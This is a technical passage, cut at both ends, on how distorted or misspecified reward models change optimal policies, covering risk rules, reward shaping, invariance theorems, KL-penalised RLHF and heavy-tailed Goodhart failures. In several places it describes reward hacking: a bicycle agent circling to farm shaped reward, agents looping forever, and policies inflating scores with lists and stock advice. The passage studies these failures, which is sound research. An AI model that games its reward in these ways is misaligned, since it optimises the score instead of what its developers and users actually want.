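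Lotteries also arise without any uncertain outcome when the policy can't choose its response to each prompt independently. Suppose two prompts are equally common and only two policies are available. One gives B on both prompts, and the other gives A on the first and C on the second. Their average true rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, and their average squared rewards are 0.36 and 0.5, as in the original gamble. The problem would not arise if the policy could give C on both prompts.

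Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that real language models are limited in this way, because training can produce only models that the network's weights can represent and that stay close to the pretrained one. They prove that no algorithm given only rankings of replies can find the best available model for every set of available models and every preference. In one training run, the average loss on 100 held-out comparisons fell, but the loss on 27 of them ended higher than it began, so training improved some prompts at the expense of others.

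In the main example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another makes two improvements in style worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two prompts out of three but is far worse overall. Bradley-Terry scores may not show that it is worse, because nearly every annotator will prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice, and nearly every annotator will also prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one. The two gaps in score therefore come out about equal.

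Adding a different constant to the scores on each prompt still does not change the optimal policy here, because every available policy faces the same prompts and receives the same constants. Multiplying the scores by a different number on each prompt can change it, because this alters how much each prompt counts.

### Rules other than the average

Someone who distrusts the gaps between scores could stop averaging them. In 1988 the economist Charles Manski proposed choosing the action with the highest quantile of utility. The quantile at level t is the lowest score z for which the probability of scoring z or less is at least t, and the median is the quantile at 0.5. A quantile is always the score of one of the possible outcomes, and a monotone distortion changes that score but not which outcome it belongs to. In the opening example, the gamble's median is 0 under both rewards, so the median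 rule chooses the sure outcome before and after squaring. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022) prove in *One axiom to rule them all* that, among rules that assign a number to each probability distribution, quantiles are the only ones for which applying any continuous increasing function to the outcomes has the same effect as applying it to the resulting number.

The level t replaces curvature as the measure of attitude to risk. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, shows that level 0 corresponds to choosing the action with the best worst case, and level 1 to choosing the action with the best best case. Between these levels, the rule ignores much of the distribution of outcomes. For example, an action that leads to C with probability 0.51 and to a catastrophe otherwise has the same median as C for certain. Rostek advises against the rule where the spread of outcomes is a concern,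 as it is in most decisions about safety.

Conditional value at risk is a rule better suited to rare disasters. It averages the worst share α of the results, so with α = 0.05 it averages the worst 5 per cent. Multiplying every score by a positive number and adding a constant does the same to this average, as the axioms in *RASR* (2022) require, so positive affine changes do not alter choices. Other monotone distortions can reverse them. With α = 0.5, for example, a gamble with a 25 per cent chance of A and a 75 per cent chance of C is judged by its worst half, which consists of A and C in equal parts and averages 0.5. That is less than the value of a sure B under the true reward, but more than its value under the squared one. The rule tolerates errors in the scores of the best results as long as those results stay out of the worst share, so it suits a reward model that is accurate about bad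 outcomes and imprecise about good ones.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a risk-sensitive objective with parameter α because an ordinary average lets very safe replies make up for a few very harmful ones. They train a single model whose user can set α after training, and find that feeding α directly into the model's parameters controls risk more reliably than stating it in the prompt. The gamble here is the model's random choice of reply. This randomness matters only because they subtract a KL penalty from the reward. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the highest-reward reply. The penalty also means that rescaling the reward can change the optimal policy unless the penalty is rescaled with it.

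Exponential utility is less tolerant still. It values a lottery at

(1/λ) × log(average of exp(λ × reward)).

A positive λ makes the agent risk-seeking, and a negative λ makes it risk-averse. (*Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) uses the opposite sign.) As λ approaches 0, the value approaches the ordinary average. It approaches the best outcome when λ is very large and positive, and the worst outcome when λ is very large and negative. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) trains language models with a positive λ so that they keep exploring replies that are unlikely but score highly.

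Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to this value, so it changes no choice. Multiplying every reward by k has the same effect on choices as multiplying λ by k. With λ = −1, a 70 per cent chance of C and a 30 per cent chance of A is worth 0.58, so the policy prefers a sure B at 0.6. If a reward model halves all the scores, the gamble is worth 0.32 and B only 0.30, so the policy takes the gamble. This matters in practice because comparisons often leave the unit of the reward undetermined. A value of λ that makes a policy sensibly cautious with one reward model may make it reckless with another. One remedy is entropic value at risk, a related measure that sets λ by optimisation and ranks choices the same way after rescaling. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists it among the coherent measures, a class that excludes the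 exponential rule.

| Rule for comparing lotteries | Add a constant | Multiply by a positive number | Any other monotone distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected reward | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Highest quantile at a fixed level | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Highest average over the worst share | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Highest exponential utility | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe, with few exceptions |

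(The exceptions in the last row are changes that turn exp(λ × reward) into a positive multiple of itself plus a constant.)

### Is expected utility the right rule?

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described choices that conflict with the independence condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with 100 numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
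|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and also L3 to L4. If they maximised expected utility, the first preference would mean that 0.34 × u(2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.01 × u(0), and the second would mean that 0.34 × u(2,400) is smaller. No utilities satisfy both conditions, so a developer could not make a policy that maximises expected reward show both preferences by changing the reward for each amount of money.

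In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), the philosopher Lara Buchak concludes that the averaging is at fault. She treats utilities, probabilities and attitude to risk as separate components of a decision. Her rule starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds the increase in utility at each step to a better outcome, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting that better outcome or one above it. r goes from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1, and r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person has a convex r, which gives little weight to unlikely gains. With r(p) = p^1.3 and dollars as utilities, the formula reproduces both of Allais's preferences, valuing L2 at 2,400 and L1 at 2,393, and L3 at 592 and L4 at 590.

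Accepting this theory doesn't make monotone distortion any safer. Buchak's utilities are also unique only up to a positive affine change, and with the same r the opening example still goes wrong. The gamble is worth 0.41 both before and after squaring, while the sure outcome falls from 0.60 to 0.36. But on her view an undistorted reward can also produce the wrong policy if training simply averages it. This cautious person would want a 67.5 per cent chance of C before giving up B, whereas averaging the true rewards favours the gamble at any chance above 60 per cent. A concave distortion that raised B to 0.675 would correct that choice, though Allais's example shows that no distortion corrects every choice. The theory also includes a measure used in practice, the average over the worst share α, as the special case in which r(p) is 0 up to p = 1 − α and then rises in a straight line to 1.

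The dispute affects what developers should ask people. One person might not be able to enjoy a second cup of coffee, while another enjoys every cup equally but hates gambling. Both may prefer one cup to an even chance of none or two, and expected utility theory would then give them the same concave utilities. If asked how much better two cups are than one, they would give different scores, and averaging the second person's scores over a gamble's outcomes would ignore their dislike of gambling. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that the economist Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility without risk "a meaningless concept", while Allais disagreed. If Arrow was right, even perfect answers about strength of preference might not be on the scale that gambles require, and only choices between gambles could show whether they were.

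Defenders of expected utility usually reply that Allais's table describes the outcomes too coarsely. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 brings regret, so the $0 in L1 is worse than the $0 in L3, and giving them different utilities removes the contradiction. On this account, the dangerous error is a reward that depends only on the final result. Such a reward gives the same score to two outcomes of different value, and no increasing function of the score can separate them. Critics object that if outcomes may be divided this finely, almost any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility.

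Others accept the table and call the preferences irrational. They argue that people who violate independence will make plans they later abandon, or refuse free information. On this view, training should target expected utility, even where people choose otherwise, and fitting a reward to their choices between gambles would distort it.

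## Rewards added up over many steps

An agent that repairs a program or books a journey acts many times, receives a reward at each step, and is usually judged by the total. A monotone distortion of each step's reward can change which path has the highest total, even when nothing depends on chance. Suppose a steady path gives rewards of 2 and 2, while an uneven path gives 3 and 0. The steady path is better, by 4 to 3. But if a reward model squares each step's reward, the uneven path scores higher, by 9 to 8.

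Squaring each step's reward favours paths that concentrate their reward in a few steps, and taking square roots favours paths that spread it out. With square roots, a path with rewards of 1 and 1 scores 2 and the uneven path scores 1.73, although their true totals are 2 and 3. Both errors come from distorting the rewards before adding them. If a reward model instead scores each finished path as a whole and squares the total, the steady path gets 16 and the uneven path gets 9, so the better path still ranks higher.

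### States, actions and returns

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. These probabilities are called the dynamics. There is also a distribution of starting states, a reward R(s, a, s′) for reaching state s′ from state s by action a, and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. The return of a path is

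G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where R₀ is the reward for the first step. With γ = 0.9, the steady path beats the uneven one by 3.8 to 3, and after squaring it loses by 7.6 to 9.

Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return available from state s, and let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The two are linked by the Bellman equation:

Q\*(s, a) = average of [R(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′)] over the possible next states.

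An action a is optimal in state s if Q\*(s, a) equals V\*(s). The difference Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) is the action's advantage, which is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other.

### Potential-based shaping

Developers sometimes distort a reward on purpose. An agent whose only large reward comes at the end of a long task may take a very long time to find that reward, so developers add smaller ones along the way. This is called reward shaping. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which additions leave the optimal policy unchanged.

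Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example of an unsafe added reward. A bicycle has to pass through four places in a row to reach a goal. Each move has a reward of -1, except the move into the goal, which has a reward of 100, so a direct ride earns 97. If every forward move earns an extra 3, a forward move that doesn't reach the goal has a reward of 2, while a backward move still has a reward of -1. The bicycle then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can earn more by doing this forever than by finishing. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

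The remedy is to take back 3 for every backward move. In general, one gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a path through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between Φ(s₀) and γⁿΦ(sₙ) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. If the task can end, we set the potential of every final state to zero, because otherwise the leftover term would add more reward to some endings than to others. In both cases, the new return is the old return minus Φ(s₀).

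The agent has no control over where it starts, so shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore doesn't change, and the optimal policy stays optimal. Since the derivation doesn't use the probabilities of the next states, the result holds in every environment with the same discount factor. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is a special case of shaping if the task never ends, but not if the agent can affect when it ends.

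Ng and colleagues also proved that any added term that is not potential-based makes a worse policy optimal for some environment and some true reward. The only other change that is safe in general is multiplying the reward by a positive number. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the case without discounting: the additions around any loop must sum to zero. If a loop has a positive sum, one can construct a task in which the agent should leave the loop but earns more by staying, and if the sum is negative, one in which it should stay but earns more by leaving. If every loop sums to zero, the additions between two states come to the same total by every route. The added term is then potential-based, because the potential of a state can be defined as the total along any route to it from some fixed state.

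This half of the theorem concerns additions that must be safe whatever the true reward is. For a particular true reward, other additions may also be safe. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which only one action in one state is ever rewarded. The reward is 1 if the action leads to one state and 0.5 if it leads to another. Swapping the two numbers is neither shaping nor rescaling, yet it leaves the order of all policies unchanged under any dynamics, because taking that action is still the only way to get any reward.

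Potential-based shaping doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can greatly affect how quickly an agent finds it. Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate of Q\*. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial estimates come from the potential. A good potential therefore works like a good first guess. The ideal potential is V\*, because the optimal value of every state under the shaped reward is then zero and the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. A misleading potential also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but an agent with limited training time may never reach that policy.

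### The exact answer for one environment

Often a distortion only has to be harmless in the environment where the agent will work. Skalse and colleagues determine exactly which distortions are harmless in that case. They treat a policy, or a body of data, as something computed from the reward, and they group together all the rewards that produce the same result. They call this grouping an invariance partition. Anything further computed from that result is also the same for every reward in the group. For example, if two rewards have the same Q\*, any policy calculated from Q\* is the same for both.

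In a fixed environment, changing the rewards for an action's possible results is harmless if the action's average reward stays the same. For example, a reward model might give 0.4 and 0.6 to two equally likely results whose true rewards are 0 and 1. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. It can also assign any reward to a transition that cannot happen.

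The full class is much larger. Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the learned one. They have the same optimal policies exactly when one can assign a number Ψ(s) to each state so that, for every state s and action a,

average of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality if a is optimal in s under R₁ and strict inequality if it is not. Skalse and colleagues call such a change an optimality-preserving transformation. The condition makes Ψ a solution of the Bellman equation for an optimal agent under R₂. That equation has only one solution, so Ψ must be the optimal value function of R₂, and the actions that reach equality are the optimal ones.

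Many reward functions satisfy the condition. We can construct one by choosing any value for every state, giving each optimal action exactly the reward that supports those values, and giving every other action any reward smaller than the one that would support them.

In an example with two states, X and Y, and γ = 0.5, the agent can stay in its current state or move to the other, and its actions always succeed. The reward is 1 for staying in X, 3 for staying in Y, and 0 for moving. The optimal policy is to move from X to Y and stay there, which gives V\*(X) = 3 and V\*(Y) = 6. The distorted reward keeps this policy optimal but has new values Ψ(X) = 10 and Ψ(Y) = 4. The reward for moving from X must then be 8, because 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 10, and the reward for staying in Y must be 2, because 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. The reward for staying in X can be anything below 5, and the reward for moving from Y can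 be anything below −1. In this example, both are −4.

| | Stay in X | Move from X to Y | Stay in Y | Move from Y to X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Distorted reward | −4 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| Q\* under the true reward | 2.5 | 3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Q\* under the distorted reward | 1 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

The optimal policy is the same under both rewards, although the distortion isn't monotone. The two moves have the same true reward but distorted rewards of 8 and −4. Shaping and rescaling together can't produce this distortion either, because shaping leaves the return lost by taking a wrong action unchanged in every state, and rescaling multiplies all such losses by the same number. Here, the wrong action loses 0.5 in X and 4.5 in Y under the true reward, but 9 in X and 3 in Y under the distorted reward.

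The distortion does harm if the agent falls short of the optimum. Starting in X, a policy that always stays has a true return of 2 and a distorted return of −8, while a policy that always moves has a true return of 0 and a distorted return of 8. If training could reach only these two policies, it would select the wrong one. Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the order of all policies may be prudent, since practical algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best one. According to Skalse and Abate, two rewards put all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

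### Uses with narrower classes

Some policies depend on how much better one action is than another, as well as on which action is best. A Boltzmann-rational policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × advantage), so it makes large mistakes less often than small ones. A larger β makes its choices more consistent. With β = 1, an agent in state X of the example moves to Y 62 per cent of the time under the true reward and more than 99.9 per cent of the time under the distorted one. In Y, it stays 99 per cent of the time under the true reward and 95 per cent under the distorted one.

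Maximum-entropy policies are instead random because they maximise the return plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the actions are. Skalse and colleagues find that both kinds of policy have the same invariance class, which contains only potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The action probabilities depend only on the differences in value between actions in the same state. Shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so these differences stay the same. Doubling the reward doubles them, which changes the policy unless β is halved.

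A different set of changes preserves preferences between lotteries over whole paths. A lottery may combine paths in proportions that no policy could produce, so by the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem only positive affine changes of the return are safe. These correspond to multiplying the reward for each step by a positive number and shaping it with a potential that is the same at every starting state. Rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach don't matter. S′-redistribution is no longer safe, because a lottery can include the path where an action turned out well and leave out the path where it turned out badly.

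| What has to stay the same in a fixed environment | Potential shaping | Multiplying by a positive number | S′-redistribution | Other optimality-preserving changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Order of all policies | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Preferences between lotteries of paths | Safe if all starting states have the same potential | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

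A distortion outside one of these classes may still do little damage. To measure the damage, Skalse and Abate define a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1. They remove from each reward whatever shaping and S′-redistribution could have added, rescale the remainder to a standard length, and measure how far apart the results are. This distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst loss from optimising one reward instead of the other.

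### When the environment changes

Developers may learn a reward in a simulator and use it in the real world, where the same actions have slightly different effects. S′-redistribution is then dangerous, as it was in the earlier gamble when the odds changed, and the error can be far larger. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, learned rewards of −52 for success and 53 for failure have the correct average of 0.5 at even odds, but at a 60 per cent chance of success they average −10 instead of 0.6.

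The transfer theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this example. It starts with any true reward, any two sets of dynamics, and any table with one number for each state and action. There is always a learned reward that has the correct averages under the old dynamics and whose averages under the new dynamics match the table wherever the dynamics differ. The proof solves two equations for each action, one fixing the average under the old probabilities and the other setting the average under the new ones. Both can hold because the two sets of probabilities differ. Any data that determine the reward only up to S′-redistribution, including observations of an optimal or Boltzmann-rational agent, therefore allow rewards that are arbitrarily wrong in the new environment.

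Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with an agent that can move up, down, left or right on a grid. During learning the floor is slippery, so trying to go right lands the agent directly right, above right or below right with equal probability, and likewise for the other directions. One reward that fits their description gives −1 for landing directly to the right, 2 for landing diagonally to the right, 1 for landing directly to the left, −2 for landing diagonally to the left, and 0 for going straight up or down. On the slippery floor, trying to go right yields (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 on average, trying to go left yields −1, and the other two actions yield 0. A simple reward for going right gives the same averages. Once the floor is dry and every move succeeds, the learned reward gives 1 for going left and −1 for going right.

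They also prove that the ambiguity can reach the maximum distance of 1, at which two rewards put all policies in opposite orders, even if the dynamics differ in only one state. But a small change in the dynamics usually does much damage only when the rewards are extreme. If the chance of success had risen only from 50 to 51 per cent, the learned rewards would have had to be −524.5 and 525.5 to produce an average of −10. If rewards are confined to a range of width 1, shifting one percentage point of probability from one result to another changes an action's average reward by at most 0.01. This can still reverse a choice between actions with nearly equal average rewards, and small errors can add up over many steps.

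A reward that depends only on the state and the action, and not on the next state, rules out S′-redistribution, but it can fail in other ways. In the earlier example with states X and Y, suppose a wall now blocks the way out of X, so an agent that tries to move stays where it is. Under the true reward, the agent should stop trying to move, because choosing to stay gives a reward of 1 and a failed attempt gives 0. Under the distorted reward, each failed attempt gives 8, so the agent will keep trying forever.

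Even shaping can change the optimal policy if the reward model scores only the action and ignores the next state. With a discount factor of 0.5 and potentials of 0 for X and 10 for Y, shaping adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the reward for moving from X to Y. A model that takes the next state as an input leaves out the 5 when the move fails, but an action-only model adds it every time the agent tries.

A shaping term that is safe under all dynamics at one discount factor can still change the optimal policy at another. In another example from Skalse and Abate, an agent can go straight to its destination or make a detour through one more state. Suppose shaping with γ = 0.9 adds 90 to the first step of the detour and subtracts 100 from the next. The two changes cancel, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. If the agent instead discounts at 0.8, the detour gains 90 − 0.8 × 100 = 10, which may be enough to make it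 the better route.

### A mistaken model of comparisons

The theorems of Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data, annotators who err as expected, and finitely many states and actions. Their result for optimal policies is useful only if the agent finds an optimal policy. In practice, a reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and may misrepresent people's reasons for their choices. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) studies one such misrepresentation.

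Knox and colleagues consider annotators who compare short segments of paths. Learning algorithms usually assume that people prefer the segment with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues argue that people are more likely to judge segments by regret, meaning how far the agent's choices fell short of the best ones available. Suppose every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a total reward of −2, so an annotator who compares totals would be indifferent. But the steps towards the goal have no regret, while the steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

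If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by total reward, it learns the advantage function. In the example with X and Y, the advantages are −0.5 for staying in X, 0 for moving to Y, 0 for staying in Y and −4.5 for moving back. Using these numbers as the reward leads to the right policy. The best action in every state scores 0, so no policy can achieve a positive return, and a policy that always takes the best action achieves 0. This is true for any discount factor. The advantage is the true reward after shaping with the ideal potential V\*, plus some S′-redistribution if the results of actions are uncertain. So the mistaken assumption produces a reward that is easier to learn from than the true one. But that reward still depends on the old dynamics. With the wall in place, pushing against it would still score 0 and staying put −0.5, so the learned reward would lead to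 the wrong action.

With finite data, the learned score of the best action is no longer exactly 0 in every state. Knox and colleagues tested the consequences in small, randomly generated grid worlds, using artificial preferences based on regret. They compared training a policy on the learned function as a reward with taking the action that had the highest score. When they shifted the scores so that the best action in each state scored 0, the two methods performed identically in 90 grid worlds. Without the shift, their performance sometimes differed greatly.

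Loops cause the problem, as with the bicycle. You can't tell from comparisons of equal-length segments whether all the scores are too high or too low by a constant, which matters in a task that can end. If a loop has a positive total reward, the agent earns more by repeating it forever than by finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish even when it should carry on. Over 1,080 runs, Knox and colleagues found that the sign of the best loop's total, together with whether the truly optimal policy finishes the task, was a good predictor of which method would do better.

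Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the data. They let some segments continue past the end of the task into a final state where nothing more happens and every further step gives a reward of 0, which gives the learned scores a fixed reference point. This moved the scores of the best actions closer to 0 and improved the policies trained on them, although some bias towards or against finishing remained. With 100,000 noiseless preferences, a standard learning algorithm also learned faster from the learned function than from the true reward, as the theory of shaping would suggest. Taking the highest-scoring action directly did even better because it needed no further training.

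These experiments show that the mistake can be tolerable if people judge by regret, but the preferences were artificial, so the experiments can't show that people do. Whether people judge this way matters for chat models, which developers usually train as if each reply ended the conversation. This training ignores how a reply affects later turns if annotators consider only its immediate merit. But if they judge by regret, their choices already account for later turns, and choosing the highest-scoring reply is the right policy for the whole conversation.

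## Training with a penalty for leaving the reference model

As of 2026, most developers who train chat models on human feedback still use the KL penalty, according to Lambert. Under this penalty, the best policy no longer gives the highest-scoring reply every time. How often it gives each reply depends on the gaps between their scores.

### The optimal policy

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability of reply y under the reference model and π(y) its probability under the new policy. The objective is the sum over all replies of

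π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))].

Now define the policy

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, π₀ cancels and we are left with

β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only if π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimal policy. (The maximum, β log Z, is the exponential utility of the reference model's random reply, with λ = 1/β.)

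Dividing the formula for one reply by the formula for another removes Z:

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Adding a constant to all the scores on a prompt is harmless, even if the constant varies between prompts, because it leaves every difference between scores the same. Multiplying all scores by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Any other monotone distortion changes the policy, unless the prompt has only two possible replies. Two replies have only one difference in score, so changing it is equivalent to using a different β on that prompt. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of replies identically and still produce different policies, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

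With β = 0.25, the three replies from the earlier example come out as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Trained on the true rewards 0, 0.6, 1 | 3.4% | 22.5% | 74.1% |
| Trained on the squared rewards 0, 0.36, 1 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 86.1% |

Squaring the reward more than halves the share of B. It also raises the average true reward from 0.88 to 0.92, but only because the policy moves further from the reference model (a KL divergence of 1.05 instead of 0.82). The policy trained on the squared reward scores lower on the true objective, which includes the penalty (0.659 against 0.672). A fair test of two rewards therefore compares policies at the same KL divergence rather than the same β.

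Feature biases do harm here even when they don't change the ranking. The earlier bonus of 0.3 for B's length is harmless in best-of-N, but here it multiplies the odds of B against either of the other replies by exp(0.3/0.25), or about 3.3.

Some developers adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number then doesn't change which policy has the highest average reward within a given KL divergence of the reference model. If each prompt has its own KL limit, the multiplier can also differ between prompts.

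### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that the Bradley-Terry score is a poor choice of spacing because it gives too much weight to small improvements in replies that are already good.

Suppose two replies beat the same comparison reply with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999. Their Bradley-Terry scores exceed that reply's by log 99 = 4.60 and log 999 = 6.91. With β = 1, the gap of 2.31 makes the optimal policy's odds of giving the second reply rather than the first about 10 times the reference model's. If the comparison reply is itself good, a reader would hardly notice the difference between the two replies, and a learned reward model probably can't detect it reliably.

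To derive a better spacing, Wang and colleagues start from what training is supposed to produce. They want replies from the reference model, given that the reply is good. By Bayes' rule, the probability of y is then proportional to

π₀(y) × P(good | y).

Raising the second factor to the power 1/β makes the strength of the selection adjustable. With β = 0.1, for example, it is as if a reply had to pass ten independent judgements. The KL-penalised optimum is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(u(y)/β) for whatever score u the developer uses, so the two policies match if u(y) = log P(good | y). If "good" means preferred to the comparison reply, the Bradley-Terry model gives this probability, and the new score is

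u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r(comparison reply)),

where σ is the logistic function. In the example, u is log 0.99 for one reply and log 0.999 for the other, so the odds change by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. At β = 0.1 the contrast is far greater: a factor of about 11 billion under the raw score and 1.09 under the new one.

The transformation is strictly increasing. It is almost a straight line with a slope of 1 when a reply's reward is well below the comparison reply's, and it flattens towards zero when the reward is well above. Training therefore concentrates on prompts where the policy still does badly.

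The score of the comparison reply serves as a centre for each prompt. A centre is necessary because Bradley-Terry training leaves a constant undetermined on every prompt, and the log-sigmoid's effect depends on that constant. If two replies to a prompt score 0 and 2, the log-sigmoid without a centre turns their gap of 2 into 0.57. If the reward model had scored both replies 5 points higher, the gap would be 0.006, and if it had scored them 5 points lower, 1.96. All three versions fit the preference data equally well. Subtracting the score of a comparison reply to the same prompt removes the constant before the log-sigmoid is applied.

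Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue. They trained reward models with 220 million parameters, then used them to train the smallest PaLM-2 model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. For harmlessness, the comparison was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. They repeated the training with many values of β. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every KL divergence, according to both a larger reward model and a larger PaLM-2 model. The policies also relied less on two tricks that raised the raw score, writing lists and telling users to consult a professional.

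In a further test on helpfulness, centring the scores without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because centring does not change the optimal policy. Applying the log-sigmoid with a centre of zero for every prompt did worse than using the raw reward.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, later compared this transformation with several others. Their own proposal drops the logarithm and uses σ(r − r(comparison reply)), averaged over several replies from the reference model. This is like the calibrated reward from best-of-N, except that a narrow win counts for less than a wide one, so stretching the scale still affects it. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO and measured how often its replies beat those of the starting model, correcting for length:

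| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score standardised by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Centred log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid avoided the collapse seen with the raw score but did not improve on the starting model. The fourth row suggests that much of the difference comes from scale, not shape. At any given moment, rescaling the scores to the range 0 to 1 is a positive affine change, which has the same effect as multiplying β by the range of the scores. Fu and colleagues set β at only 0.005 and found that a larger β also improved the win rate of the raw score. A comparison at a single β can't separate the benefit of a better curve from the benefit of a stronger penalty, so the sweep by Wang and colleagues is more informative about shape.

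Fu and colleagues also found that the centred sigmoid prevented collapse in two larger models, but it had less effect with another training algorithm, GRPO, and barely improved the best win rate reached during training. They attribute much of the benefit to the sigmoid's effect on PPO's critic, a network that predicts future reward and becomes unstable when rewards are very large. If they are right, the transformation both changes the optimal policy and helps training approach it.

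Whether the log-sigmoid corrects the reward or distorts it depends on what people want. If a reply only has to be good enough, the flattening is right. If the Bradley-Terry score is the true reward, the flattening discards real differences between good and excellent replies. (Wang and colleagues also use the transformation to add up several rewards, which belongs with the weighing of one goal against another.)

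### Heavy tails

A KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage from a wrong reward by keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can fail completely at this if the errors have heavy tails. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally, if

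exp(tx) × P(score > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

Normal and bounded distributions are light-tailed. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

Suppose a reply from the reference model scores above x with probability 1/x³, for every x of at least 1, so the average score is 1.5. Suppose the policy then raises the probability of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred, keeping the relative probabilities the same among replies above 1,000 and among the rest. Replies above 1,000 average 1,500, so the average score rises by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. If the threshold is instead a million, and the policy gives replies above it one time in 100,000, the average again rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003.

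The proof generalises this construction. The policy scores above x with probability c/x, which adds at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/x) × log[(c/x) / P(score > x)].

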